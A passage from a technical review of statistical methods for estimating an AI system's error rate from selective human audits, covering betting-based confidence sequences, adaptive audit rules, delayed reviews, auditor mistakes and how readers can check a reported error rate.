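At δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 3/(nπ_min). For 10,000 outputs, that is 0.3% if π_min is 0.10, 0.6% if it is 0.05 and 3% if it is 0.01. With π_min at 0.01, the upper-limit formula for an audit of planned length would give 6%. The betting bound is half that, and it stays valid whenever the auditor stops.

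A better formula could not lower the 3% upper bound by much. An audit that checks each item with probability 0.01 has about a 5% chance of finding no errors even when 298 of 10,000 items are wrong, an error rate of 2.98%.

The largest bet is risky, however, because a single audited error with weight 1/π_min reduces the wealth to roughly zero, and the gambler can never recover. Betting half the maximum avoids this but raises the upper bound to about 6/(nπ_min) when there are no errors. A compromise is to bet half the starting money at the largest stake and the other half at smaller stakes. The total still behaves like the wealth in a fair game, and the upper bound without errors is about 3.7% instead of 3% at π_min = 0.01. If an error turns up, the gambler can keep betting with the second half.

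### Upper bounds without a cap on the weights

The asymmetry comes from betting directly on Z_t. Karampatziakis and colleagues get the upper bound by betting on one minus the reward, which in an audit is the share of correct outputs. A lower bound of 96% on that share is an upper bound of 4% on the error rate. In its simplest form, this bet uses the terms A_t(1 − Y_t)/π_t, which are never negative, so again it needs no cap on the weights.

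The varying number of audits adds noise to the simple mirrored bet, just as it makes plain weighting very imprecise for the share of correct outputs. Under design B, this bet would need about 1.3 million outputs to reject an error rate of 3.8%, compared with 24,000 for the direct bet.

Karampatziakis and colleagues reduce this noise by adding a second bet on A_t/π_t − 1, which has mean zero because the weights average 1. But if the two stakes are equal and opposite, the combined bet is proportional to

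−(A_t/π_t − 1) + [A_t(1 − Y_t)/π_t − (1 − m)] = m − A_t Y_t/π_t,

which is the direct bet again, and its stake needs the cap. Their method accordingly assumes a known largest weight. An auditor can therefore avoid the cap or remove the noise from the number of audits, but this pair of bets does not do both fully.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues derive confidence sequences whose widths depend on the observed variance rather than on the largest weight, which can be unknown or even have no limit. In their example, a trial gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but gives it to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are then 5, but the largest is 1,000, so a bound that scales with the largest weight would be much too wide. Even if the weights have no limit, the widths of these sequences can shrink to zero, in one version at a rate of √(ln ln n / n), provided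 that the weighted terms have a finite variance or satisfy a similar condition.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues also cover error rates that change over time. A gambler who bets against one fixed m assumes θ is constant. If θ drifts, the auditor can instead estimate the average rate over the outputs seen so far. The overlap of earlier intervals is then no longer a valid confidence interval, because each interval is for a different average.

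The standard interpretation of these intervals requires the drift not to depend on which actions the experimenter took. This condition fails if the developer patches the model whenever an audit finds an error, because a different draw of audits would have led to different outputs. The intervals remain valid for a rate conditional on what actually happened. An auditor can report this rate as the average for the patched sequence of models, but not as the rate the original model would have had.

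### Betting on a learned combination

The bets so far use only the weighted audit results. Gao and colleagues also use the predictions for outputs that nobody has audited. For each candidate m, they compute three quantities:

- the weighted difference between the audit result and the candidate, A_t(Y_t − m)/π_t;
- the deviation of the weight from its mean, A_t/π_t − 1;
- that deviation multiplied by a prediction fitted to earlier audits.

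All three have mean zero given the history if m is the true rate. Only the first has a nonzero mean when m is wrong, and the other two serve as control variates. Gao and colleagues therefore add them up with coefficients that maximize the combined score's sensitivity to a wrong m, relative to the score's standard deviation. They estimate the coefficients from past outputs, separately for each m, and fix them before the next output arrives. The combined score S_t(m) still has mean zero at the true rate, so a gambler can bet on it.

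Instead of choosing one stake, they spread the starting money over a range of stakes β, positive and negative, and leave each share on its own stake. The total wealth is the average of

Π (1 + βS_t(m))

over that range, where Π denotes the product over the outputs so far. The auditor keeps every m whose total wealth is below 1/δ. The values kept may have gaps between them, so Gao and colleagues report the smallest interval that contains them all.

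The method is named after empirical likelihood, which tests a value without assuming a particular distribution. To test m, the analyst assigns each observation a probability so that the weighted average of the scores S_t(m) is zero and the product of the probabilities is as large as possible. If this product is much smaller than it would be with equal probabilities, the data contradict m. The logarithm of the ratio of the equal-probability product to this product equals the largest value of Σ ln(1 + βS_t(m)) over the permitted stakes β, which is the logarithm of the wealth of a gambler who knew the best constant stake in advance.

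A real gambler does not know that stake, so the money has to be spread over a range of stakes. For one combined score, this divides the wealth by roughly √n, up to a constant factor. Betting on the three quantities separately would require a range of stakes for each and would divide the wealth by roughly n^(3/2). At 10,000 outputs, these factors are 100 and one million. Gao and colleagues prove that, in large samples, learning the combination first loses none of the relevant evidence about m, so there is no need to accept the larger reduction.

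They also prove that, in large samples, no valid procedure can consistently accumulate evidence faster than theirs. For a candidate error rate at a small distance Δ from the truth, the logarithm of their wealth grows like nΔ²/(2V), where V is the variance under the best audit rule with the same floor and budget. Reaching this rate requires the fitted models to converge to the truth, but the coverage guarantee holds even if they don't converge.

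The floor π_min still caps the stakes, because they must keep the wealth positive for every possible score, and the largest possible score grows in proportion to 1/π_min. The deviation A_t/π_t − 1 can push the combined score far in either direction, so in this construction the cap restricts the lower end of the interval as well as the upper one.

### Betting in a fixed pool

Lin and colleagues bet on the results of audits drawn without replacement from a fixed pool. Before each audit, they predict the error rate f_g among the unaudited records of each group g. This gives a predicted rate θ̂ for the whole pool, which counts the audited records at their known values and the rest at their predicted ones. After auditing a record from group g, they compute

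Z = θ̂ + R_g/(N p_g) · (Y − f_g),

where the pool has N records, R_g of them unaudited in group g, and p_g is the probability of choosing that group. As before, Z has mean θ given the history.

For each candidate m, two gamblers bet on Z − m in opposite directions, following a method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2024) developed for the means of bounded quantities. The auditor rejects m when either gambler's wealth reaches 2/δ. If m is correct, each gambler has a probability of at most δ/2 of ever reaching that threshold, so the probability of rejecting the correct m is at most δ.

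With a pool, the auditor can limit the bets without a permanent floor, because knowing every R_g and p_g before each audit gives the range of the next Z. In the running example, with p_g = 0.55 for the flagged group and no predictions, Z is at most 2 in the first audit. A gambler who makes the largest bet on a low error rate then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m/2) if the audit finds no error. If the range stayed the same, 1,000 audits without an error would give an upper bound of about 0.6% with a threshold of 1/δ, the same as design B gives for 10,000 outputs.

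The range shrinks as the pool empties. If only 100 unflagged records remain and the auditor still chooses that group with probability 0.45, an error among them adds 100/(10,000 × 0.45), or 2.2 percentage points, to Z, compared with 200 points at the start. The smaller range lets the gamblers make much larger bets. The audit also rules out some values with certainty, because the error rate cannot be lower than the number of errors found divided by N.

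Lin and colleagues keep the range small by choosing a share ε of the audits in proportion to the number of records left in each group. The probability p_g is then at least ε times the group's share of the unaudited records, so the factor R_g/(N p_g) cannot exceed 1/ε. This works like the minimum audit probability in a stream, but it limits the order in which the auditor checks records and becomes less restrictive as fewer records remain.

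### Results that arrive late

Human audits often take days, and the auditor may want to check the confidence interval before all the results are in. Leaving out the outputs still under review can bias the estimate. For example, if reviewers take longer to confirm an error than to approve a correct output, the early results will understate the error rate.

Ao and colleagues keep every output in the calculation and set the residual terms of pending audits to zero for the time being. Once all the results are in, each of these terms will lie between −1/π_min and 1/π_min. If P audits are pending after n outputs, the provisional estimate can therefore differ from the complete one by at most

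P / (nπ_min).

The confidence sequence is valid for the complete estimate, so widening the provisional interval by this amount on each side is enough. This holds for any delays, including delays that depend on the audit results. Audit probabilities may depend on the reviewers' workload and on results that have already come back, but not on pending ones. If the estimate uses a fitted prediction, the auditor must keep the value from when the audit was requested, even if the model has changed since.

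With 10,000 outputs, π_min = 0.05 and 20 pending audits, the correction is 4 percentage points. This adds little to a half-width of 94 points but would dominate the width of a betting bound. The auditor can reduce the correction by using the recorded probability of each pending audit instead of the floor. If 11 of the 20 outputs are flagged and 9 are unflagged, as would be typical for design B, the pending terms add up to at most 11/0.55 + 9/0.05 = 200, and the correction falls to 2 points.

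A similar worst-case calculation works for direct bets on A_t Y_t/π_t. The auditor treats every pending output as correct when computing the lower bound and as an error when computing the upper bound. Both choices can only understate the gambler's wealth, so neither can cause a false rejection. The upper bound is affected much more. If the gambler bets half the maximum, each pending unflagged audit provisionally halves the gambler's wealth, so nine of them would divide it by about 500 until their results came back.

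It is often better to wait for pending audits and, in the meantime, compute the interval only from the outputs before the oldest one. The length of this completed part depends on the delays, and possibly on the audit results, which would invalidate an ordinary interval. A confidence sequence is valid at all lengths at once, including this one. Ao and colleagues use this approach in an experiment with a queue of reviews.

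The queue experiment also shows that requesting more audits can delay the decision to stop. If requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the backlog grows and the results needed for stopping arrive later. When delays have a fixed upper limit, so does the number of pending audits, and the correction shrinks as 1/n, faster than the rest of the interval, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n. An audit that is never returned stays pending forever. The worst-case correction can absorb a few such losses, but an auditor who uses only the unbroken run of completed audits cannot move past the first missing one until someone repeats the review.

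## How many audits adaptive sampling has saved in experiments

Published savings usually come from comparing one complete method with another, so they combine the effects of the audit rule, the predictions and the confidence bound. Good predictions and a tight bound can also be used with uniform auditing, which is simpler to run. In experiments on estimating an average that separate these effects, the audit rule saved 4% to 26% of the audits, and better predictions and bounds saved more in every case.

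### Where the saving on the Kenyan records came from

Lin and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in their Kenyan wildlife records to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. Over 100 runs, their method needed a median of 603 audits, compared with 4,021 for an older confidence sequence. In other tests on the same records, they included two versions intermediate between these methods, which break the saving into steps.

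| Version | Median audits | Saved compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Older confidence sequence, uniform sampling | 4,021 | |
| Betting bound, uniform sampling, same prediction for every record | 2,450 | 39% |
| Betting bound, uniform sampling, learned predictions | 814 | 67% |
| Betting bound, learned audit rule, learned predictions | 603 | 26% |

The audit rule accounts for only 211 of the 3,418 audits saved. The learned predictions save the most because some submitted labels are wrong far more often than others, and the model soon learns which. The audit rule also depends on those predictions, because it reduces to uniform sampling if every record has the same predicted error rate.

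The gain from the audit rule was smaller on the three public datasets in the same study. CIFAR-10N contains image labels from crowd workers, ReImageNet contains corrected labels for a standard image benchmark, and CleanCoNLL contains words from news articles, tagged as names or other text. The target precision and number of runs were the same.

| Dataset | Share of wrong labels | Older sequence | Betting bound, uniform | Betting bound, learned rule | Saved by the rule |
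|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | about 18% | 4,021 | 814 | 603 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10N | about 17% | 4,035 | 980 | 790 | 19% |
| ReImageNet | 8.1% | 2,216 | 1,539 | 1,394 | 9% |
| CleanCoNLL | 1.2% | 435 | 293 | 281 | 4% |

ReImageNet has 964 groups of records, so 1,394 audits average fewer than two per group, which leaves little data to learn from. In CleanCoNLL, 293 uniform audits find only three or four errors. CleanCoNLL's error rate is the closest of the datasets' to the running example's 2.9%, so the evidence for large savings when errors are rare is weak.

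One competing method, which sampled uniformly and used the predictions only to reduce the variance, had a lower median than the learned rule on CleanCoNLL, at 233 audits. However, it reached the target within 5,000 audits in only 75 of 100 runs, while the learned rule always did. Another method, designed for financial audits, picked records in proportion to their predicted error probability. On the Kenyan and CIFAR-10N records, its median run had not finished after 5,000 audits.

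The learned audit rule saved a much larger share of audits when the estimate depended mainly on some of the records. Lin and colleagues also estimated an F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, for the 351 ReImageNet classes that represent man-made objects. The learned rule needed 2,250 audits and uniform sampling needed 7,638, a saving of 71%. The saving was only 9% when they estimated the overall share of wrong labels in the same dataset. Targeting audits may therefore help more when an auditor wants the error rate for one product or language than when they want the overall rate.

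### Savings over other adaptive methods

Gao and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. They estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as a judge, agreed with the human choice. The stream had 10,000 comparisons, the audit budget was 20%, and three cheaper models supplied the automated scores. Their method needed about 870 human labels to get a confidence sequence ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

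That 21% saving is relative to the robust sampling method of Li, Zrnic and Candès, not to uniform auditing. Their method is itself adaptive, and a betting bound was added so that it could stop at any time. Against the same method and at the same width, the saving was 15% for the average political leaning of news articles (483 labels against 566) and 17% for the share of headlines containing misinformation (616 against 742).

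The simulation that Gao and colleagues used to compare audit rules also lets us compare complete methods with uniform auditing. The next table gives the average number of labels each method needed to reach a confidence sequence ten points wide, over 500 runs with a 20% budget.

| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 620 |
| Active inference (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) | 734 |
| Robust sampling (Li, Zrnic and Candès) | 781 |
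| Uniform auditing with predictions | 880 |
| Adaptive rule based on online optimisation | 1,121 |

The 2024 method, which many of the later ones build on, needed 17% fewer audits than uniform auditing, but the online-optimisation rule needed 27% more.

The full method saved 30% of the labels compared with uniform auditing, but only part of this saving came from the audit rule. With everything else fixed, the learned rule saved 10.4% of the labels at a width of six points. With uniform auditing, the new way of combining predictions and betting saved 36.4% at a width of seven points, compared with betting on the standard prediction-corrected estimate. These two figures are for different widths, so they can't be added to get an exact total, but an auditor could have had the larger saving without changing how items were selected.

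The differences were smaller when each method computed a single interval at the planned end of the audit. With a 20% budget, the average interval was 3.4 points wide for the new method, 3.6 for the 2024 method and 3.7 for uniform auditing with predictions. Since width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, the new method could match uniform auditing's width with about 16% fewer labels. With a 5% budget, or about 500 labels, the average width was 7.0 points for the new method and 7.4 for both the 2024 method and uniform auditing. Gao and colleagues also tested balanced active inference, another adaptive method, and its intervals were wider than those from uniform auditing at all four budgets.

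### The measured price of stopping at any time

In this simulation, allowing the auditor to stop at any time required more extra labels than the audit rule saved. After all 10,000 items and about 2,000 labels, the confidence sequence of Gao and colleagues was 5.4 points wide, while their interval for an audit whose length is fixed in advance was 3.4 points wide. With only 1,000 labels, the fixed-length interval was 4.9 points wide, still narrower than the confidence sequence with twice as many labels.

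Using the betting confidence sequence increased the number of audits somewhat less on the Kenyan records. With uniform sampling and no useful predictions, it needed 2,450 audits, compared with 1,481 for the normal interval that Lin and colleagues planned from the true variance. An auditor with no idea of the rate would have to plan for the worst case, a rate of 50%, for which the normal formula requires about 2,500 audits. With the confidence sequence, the auditor doesn't have to guess the rate and can stop when the interval is narrow enough.

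When errors are rare, comparing audit counts with the normal formula can be misleading, because the formula may give a sample size too small for the normal approximation to hold. On CleanCoNLL, it gives 119 audits, while the adaptive confidence sequence, which remains valid, needed 281. At an error rate of 1.2%, 119 uniform audits have a 24% chance of finding no errors, in which case the normal interval has zero width.

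Being able to stop early is most useful when the auditor has little idea of the error rate, or when an early answer would change a decision. For a monthly report on a system whose error rate is roughly known, setting the number of audits in advance usually means fewer audits are needed.

### Choosing the best system

Ao and colleagues reported larger savings in the March 2026 version of their paper, but for selecting the best of several systems rather than estimating an error rate. In a synthetic test with four configurations and 20 runs per setting, targeted auditing reduced the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with uniform auditing. When the best configuration led by ten points, the average cost fell from 1,552 to 809 units, where a judge's score cost 1 unit and a human audit cost 20.

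The simulated judge made this an easy case for targeting. Its score was the true outcome, 0 or 1, plus 0.1 and random noise, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Bad outcomes therefore scored around 0.1 and good ones close to 1, so a cut-off in the middle would have separated them almost perfectly. In another test, half of the cases had five times the residual variance of the other half. Targeting saved 21.2% when the variances were known in advance and only 7.8% when they had to be estimated.

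The paper's confidence bound also could not have ended these runs. At the usual audit rate of 10%, a cost of 1,552 covers about 517 evaluations. Even if all of them tested one configuration, the bound would be wider than plus or minus 100 points, too wide to confirm a ten-point lead. The saving must therefore depend on a less strict stopping criterion than the one the paper proves valid. This is consistent with the November version's test of these bounds, in which no run stopped.

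The support-ticket result in the March version is also weaker than it looks. The method chose the best of three configurations in all 40 trials, with about 90% lower audit cost. But it audited 10% of cases, and any 10% sample would reduce the cost by 90% compared with auditing everything. The three configurations were about equally accurate, and the best one won because its answers were shorter and the score penalised length, which a computer can measure without human audits. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human preferences, the same method identified the best of six models in only 32% of 40 trials.

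The November version drops the 48–50% saving and the support-ticket trials from its main experiments. Ao and colleagues instead had four configurations classify the same 385 queries from BANKING77, a dataset of banking queries labelled by customer intent, to find one whose accuracy was within one point of the best. Over 400 repetitions, uniform sampling needed 222 labels on average. Sampling only the queries on which the configurations disagreed needed 28, and choosing adaptively among those queries needed 24.

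Most of this saving comes from a fixed rule of skipping the 338 queries to which all four configurations gave the same answer, since labeling them could not change the comparison. Skipping them would be wrong when estimating an error rate, because all four configurations can make the same mistake.

A second experiment in the November version measured how much it helps to see an output's observables before deciding whether to audit it. In simulations with three configurations and 1,000 runs per setting, seeing them first reduced total cost by 14% when the configurations' results were independent and by 9% when they were correlated. Part of the saving in the independent case may reflect a higher risk of error, because the procedure that used the observables chose wrongly 47 times and the other 30 times, both within the permitted 50.

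These procedures choose from a short list of possible probability models and assume that one of them is correct. When Ao and colleagues shifted the true probabilities by 2.5 points from those on the list, the procedure chose the wrong configuration in 433 of 1,000 runs. Weighted estimates with recorded audit probabilities do not have this weakness, because a wrong model only makes them less precise.

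The best audit rule also depends on the decision the audits are meant to inform. In the November test on MT-Bench, a rule designed to minimise the variance of the estimates needed 36% more audits than one that did not use the judge's scores and selected the comparison most likely to settle the ranking. Adding the judge's scores to the second rule reduced the number of audits it needed by only 3%.

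### What the large savings have in common

Large savings from the audit rule require outputs that differ in how predictable their audit results are. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the most that targeting can achieve. With ideal predictions and no audit probability at the floor or ceiling, the best rule reduces the variance per output by

Var(σ(X)) / b,

where σ(X) is the standard deviation of the audit result given the observables and b is the average audit probability. If σ is the same for every output, there is nothing to gain.

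In the running example, σ is 0.40 for flagged outputs and 0.10 for unflagged ones, so the best rule reduces the variance per output by 0.081, from 0.252 under uniform auditing. It therefore needs about 32% fewer outputs and audits for the same precision. An auditor can estimate this percentage saving from a small uniform sample before building anything more complicated. If it is below about 10%, uniform auditing with good predictions is probably better.

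The differences must also be predictable early in the audit. Lin and colleagues tested this on the Kenyan records by distorting the predicted error probabilities. Moderate overconfidence reduced the saving from 26% to 8%. With strong overconfidence, the learned rule needed 43% more audits than uniform sampling, even though it still ranked the groups correctly. The saving disappeared when they reversed the ranking for the first 25 audits. When they reversed it for the first 100, the rule needed 17% more audits than uniform sampling.

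Adaptive sampling saves a larger share of audits when the precision target is stricter, because the sampling rule can use earlier results to choose more of the audits. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the saving over the 2024 method grew from 16% at an interval width of ten points to 24% at six. On the news articles, the saving over robust sampling grew from 15% to 23% across the same range of widths.

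All of these studies used simulated results or existing human labels. Lin and colleagues describe their Kenyan study as a retrospective replay of expert corrections. The audit counts therefore leave out the time and money needed to build and maintain the system, wait for reviewers and refit the model.

Whether the saving covers that cost depends mainly on the price of an audit. Saving 26% of 1,000 audits is worth $52 at $0.20 per review, the example price used by Ao and colleagues, and $13,000 if each review takes $50 of an expert's time. A fixed rule costs less and is an alternative when the auditor already has a rough idea of the error rates.

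## Checking a reported error rate

People who receive an error rate from a selective audit usually didn't watch the audit, and they can learn little about the true rate from the results alone. Under design C, the auditor finds about 183 errors in 1,000 audits. The 9,000 unaudited outputs could all be correct or all be errors, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 91.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives this range for a general audit and distinguishes it from a confidence interval. Only random selection with known probabilities narrows the range, so a reader should check the selection record first.

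### What the report has to contain

A reader needs the following items to recompute the estimate and run the checks below:

- the total number of outputs, the period and the model version, with a note of any outputs left out;
- the definition of an error, and how many people judged each case;
- the audit rule and the date of every change to it;
- the recorded probability of every output, audited or not, and the random seed behind each draw;
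- the floor, π_min;
- for each band of audit probabilities, the number of outputs, audits selected, audits completed and errors found;
- the formula for the estimate, including any predictions or caps on the weights;
- the type of interval and its stated coverage;
- the stopping rule, and when the auditor chose it.

A developer who can't release individual outputs can still publish the table of bands. The type of interval reported has to suit the stopping rule. If the auditor stopped because the interval's width had fallen below a target, only a confidence sequence keeps its stated coverage.

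### Checking the draws

The average of A_t/π_t over all outputs should be close to 1, because each term has mean 1. Its standard deviation is

√((E[1/π] − 1)/n),

which is 0.03 for design A, 0.04 for design B and 0.09 for design C. An average of 0.85 would therefore be alarming under design B but unremarkable under design C.

In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) describe checking the recorded probabilities as one of the most critical steps in their work on search logs. One of their tests compares the number of times the system took an action with the number expected from those probabilities. For an audit, the same test compares the number of audits in each band with the expected number. Design B should give about 550 flagged and 450 unflagged audits, with standard deviations of 16 and 21.

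Such tests miss some problems, such as an auditor swapping a dull case for a more suspicious one in the same band, which changes neither the counts nor the average weight. Li, Chen and colleagues also describe logging a random seed for every draw, so that anyone can repeat the draw and check whether it selected the audited case. They warn that small mistakes in the recorded probability matter most when the probability is near zero. If design C audits unflagged outputs with probability 0.02 but the recorded probability is 0.01, the estimate rises by 0.9 percentage points. The same 0.01 error for flagged outputs changes the estimate by only 0.02 points.

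A low average weight does not prove that the record is wrong. When some probabilities are extremely small, most samples miss the rare items with enormous weights, so the average tends to be too low. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) ran this check on advertising logs with some probabilities that small. For banners showing two products, the average weight for a uniformly random choice of products was 0.93, and its 99% normal interval excluded 1.

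### Effective sample size and its limit

The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are. With w = 1/π for each audited output, it is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of audits if all weights are the same, and falls towards 1 as one weight becomes much larger than the rest. The table gives typical values for 1,000 audits.

| Design | Effective sample size | Largest effect of one error, in points | Unflagged errors found | Standard error, in points |
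|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.54 |
| B | 550 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.46 |
| C | 111 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Neyman | 805 | 0.13 | 6.7 | 0.43 |

The effective sample size correctly singles out design C, but it ranks uniform auditing above Neyman allocation, which has the smallest standard error. Uniform auditing would need about 1,600 audits to match that standard error. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weights, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. A useful risk score breaks this assumption by design, because it gives small weights to the outputs most likely to be errors. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) adds that the formula ignores the quantity being estimated and can never exceed the number of samples, so it cannot show that a design is better than uniform sampling.

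The overall figure can also be high when one group is nearly empty, as *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) warns for medical studies. Design B's figure is 550, for instance, but the single language in the earlier example gets only about 25 audits.

The last three columns are more useful for judging an error rate. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) examines the largest observation's share of the total weight alongside the effective sample size. For an error rate, the relevant share is the share among the errors, because correct outputs add nothing to the estimate. Under design C, the largest observation has only about 1% of the total weight. But if the audit found one unflagged error, that error accounts for a third of the estimate, and without it the estimate would drop from 3.0% to 2.0%.

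The calculation should cover unaudited outputs too. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) gives a counterexample in which almost every draw has a weight of 1/2 and a very rare one has a huge weight. Until the rare draw turns up, the weights look well balanced even though the estimate is still far from converging. If the auditor recorded every π_t, the reader can find huge weights that the audited sample missed by computing 1/(nπ_t) for every output, audited or not.

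The number of errors found in the least-audited group shows how precisely the audit measured that group's error rate. The relative standard error of that count is roughly one over its square root, or about 33% for nine errors and 47% for 4.5. With only 0.9 expected errors, the audit barely measures the group's error rate.

### Skipped audits

Suppose auditors skip one in five of the selected unflagged cases, perhaps because those cases are long or look fine. The estimate then falls by 0.18 points to 2.72%, because it loses a fifth of the 0.9 points that unflagged errors contribute. The average weight drops to 0.82 under both design B and design C. That is more than four standard deviations below 1 for design B but fewer than two for design C, so checking the average weight would often miss the problem under design C, which has the largest weights.

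Dividing by the completion rate of 0.8 corrects the estimate only if the skipped cases have the same error rate as the completed ones. Without that assumption, every skipped case could be an error. Design B has about 90 skipped cases with a weight of 20 each, and design C has about 18 with a weight of 100 each, so in either design the true weighted total could be 18 points higher.

A small follow-up removes the need for this bound. Under design B, auditors complete all 30 cases in a random sample of the 90 skipped ones, and each of the 30 gets three times its usual weight. The estimate is then unbiased again, whatever the reason for skipping.

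### Mistakes by auditors

Weighting corrects for how cases were chosen, so the estimate centres on the rate that auditors would report if they checked every output. If they wrongly mark 1% of the 8,910 correct unflagged outputs as errors, the estimate rises by 0.89 percentage points on average under every design. Under Design B, auditors would then report about nine errors among the unflagged outputs, about half of them false. Reviewing those nine cases again would take little work and remove most of the bias.

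Missed errors are harder to find because they are among the many cases marked correct. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. At that detection rate, a true error rate of 2.9% would be measured as 0.7% to 1.0%.

If experts settle the true answer for a separate calibration set, the analyst can correct for both kinds of mistake. Let r be the error rate based on auditors' labels, d the share of true errors that they detect and v the share of correct outputs that they wrongly mark. As with an automated judge,

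θ = (r − v) / (d − v).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the variance of the corrected estimate, which in this notation is approximately

[Var(r̂) + θ²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²v(1 − v)/m₀] / (d − v)²,

where the calibration set has m₁ true errors and m₀ correct outputs. Suppose that d is 80%, v is 1%, and the set contains 100 errors and 400 correct outputs. The standard error under design B is then 0.98 points, compared with 0.46 for perfect auditors. Even an unlimited number of audits could not bring it below 0.63 points, because the uncertainty about d and v would remain.

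The correction also assumes that auditors are equally reliable in every group. If the reader knows only that auditors detect at least 70% of errors and wrongly mark at most 1% of correct outputs, the true error rate behind a reported 2.9% could be anywhere from 1.9% to 4.1%. With no information about reliability, one label per output is not enough to determine the true rate.

### Keeping auditors attentive

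An auditor who approves every unflagged output without reading it is right 99% of the time. Asking auditors how sure they are does not reveal whether they checked carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

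*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotators tend to confirm a proposed label, partly because clear cases are common and people settle into a rhythm. Its alternative task proposes no label and shuffles objects of all classes, so annotators have to choose a different answer each time. An error audit can help prevent the same habit by hiding the risk score and mixing flagged with unflagged cases.

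Paying auditors for accuracy works badly when the AI rarely makes errors. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a reviewer who can accept an AI's answer or make an effort to check it. Effort earns extra money only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. With a fixed reward per correct answer, the payment needed to sustain a given effort therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/p. By that reasoning, auditors might need 20 times the reward to check unflagged outputs, where p is 1%, as carefully as flagged ones. More elaborate payments based only on accuracy also grow without limit as p approaches zero.

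Yin and colleagues instead plant errors in a random share ρ of the tasks and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer catches. The reward for effort now depends on ρ and the bonus, not on how often the AI fails. The planted cases do not enter the estimate, so each remaining error gets a weight of

1 / ((1 − ρ) π d).

With ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.8, an unflagged error under design B counts as 27.8 errors instead of 20. This formula assumes that auditors never mark correct outputs as errors. Yin and colleagues used a simple model of effort in their experiments, so their results don't show how people would respond. Planting errors also measures detection directly. If auditors catch 40 out of 50 planted errors, d is about 80%, give or take 11 points. That figure applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

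### Outputs with no chance of audit

A hard cut-off excludes some outputs from the audit. If design B never audits the 2,000 outputs with the lowest risk scores, the average weight falls to about 0.80. Leaving these outputs out of n brings the average back to 1, but the estimate then describes only the other 8,000. A reader can notice this from the total number of outputs in the report.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) finds the possible range of an average by setting all the unknown values to the lowest possible number, then to the highest. Here, the excluded outputs could add from zero to 20 percentage points to the overall error rate. The range narrows if the reader assumes the unknown values have a similar average to the known ones. If the excluded outputs' error rate is within one point of the 1% rate among other unflagged outputs, they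 add at most 0.4 points.

It is better to audit a random sample of the excluded outputs than to assume their error rate. If 300 audits find no errors, the 95% upper limit on that group's error rate is about 1%, or 0.2 percentage points of the overall rate. More audits of the other outputs would not help. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier of clothing images that must also handle images rotated by 20 degrees. Under a stated limit on how much the two kinds of image differ, labelling both kinds met the target precision, but no number of labels on the original images alone did.

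### Reviewers who choose their own cases

If reviewers pick cases because they suspect an error, the chance of an audit depends on the outcome in a way that nobody recorded. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this with house prices, making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to receive a label. None of the six estimation methods it tested, five of which used predictions, remained valid.

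User corrections raise the same problem. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) distinguishes between a user being shown an output, paying attention to it, detecting an error and marking it. An error may go uncorrected because any of these steps failed, so the analyst cannot count an uncorrected output as correct.

The simplest remedy is to let reviewers read whatever they like but count only the cases that the random draw selected. If the reviewers chose their cases before the draw, the analyst can instead treat those cases as a separate group with an audit probability of 1 and draw at random from the rest.

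Without a random audit, a reader can still bound the error rate. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) derives intervals for the mean when the selection probabilities are unknown but the largest is at most γ times the smallest. When each case is either an error or not, the true odds of an error lie between the observed odds divided by γ and the observed odds multiplied by γ. If reviewers found errors in 11.5% of their chosen cases and γ is 10, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 57%, even before allowing for sampling error. A reader who is confident that reviewers were at least as likely to choose errors as correct cases can lower the upper end to 11.5%.

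Automated scores can tighten such ranges. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) used language-model measurements to cut the average width by about 89%. Such methods usually require that, among cases with the same true outcome, the score is unrelated to which cases people checked. Reviewers who saw the score before choosing cases would violate that condition.

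### Probabilities reconstructed afterwards

An analyst without recorded probabilities may try to estimate them from the log. Li (2026) tested this in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* for policies that decide which people receive a limited treatment. Weighted estimates had a bias above 10% in 6.3% of test settings when they used the exact probabilities, and in 37% to 63% of settings when they used estimated ones. These were hard cases, since the best model for estimating the probabilities produced values that had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true ones.

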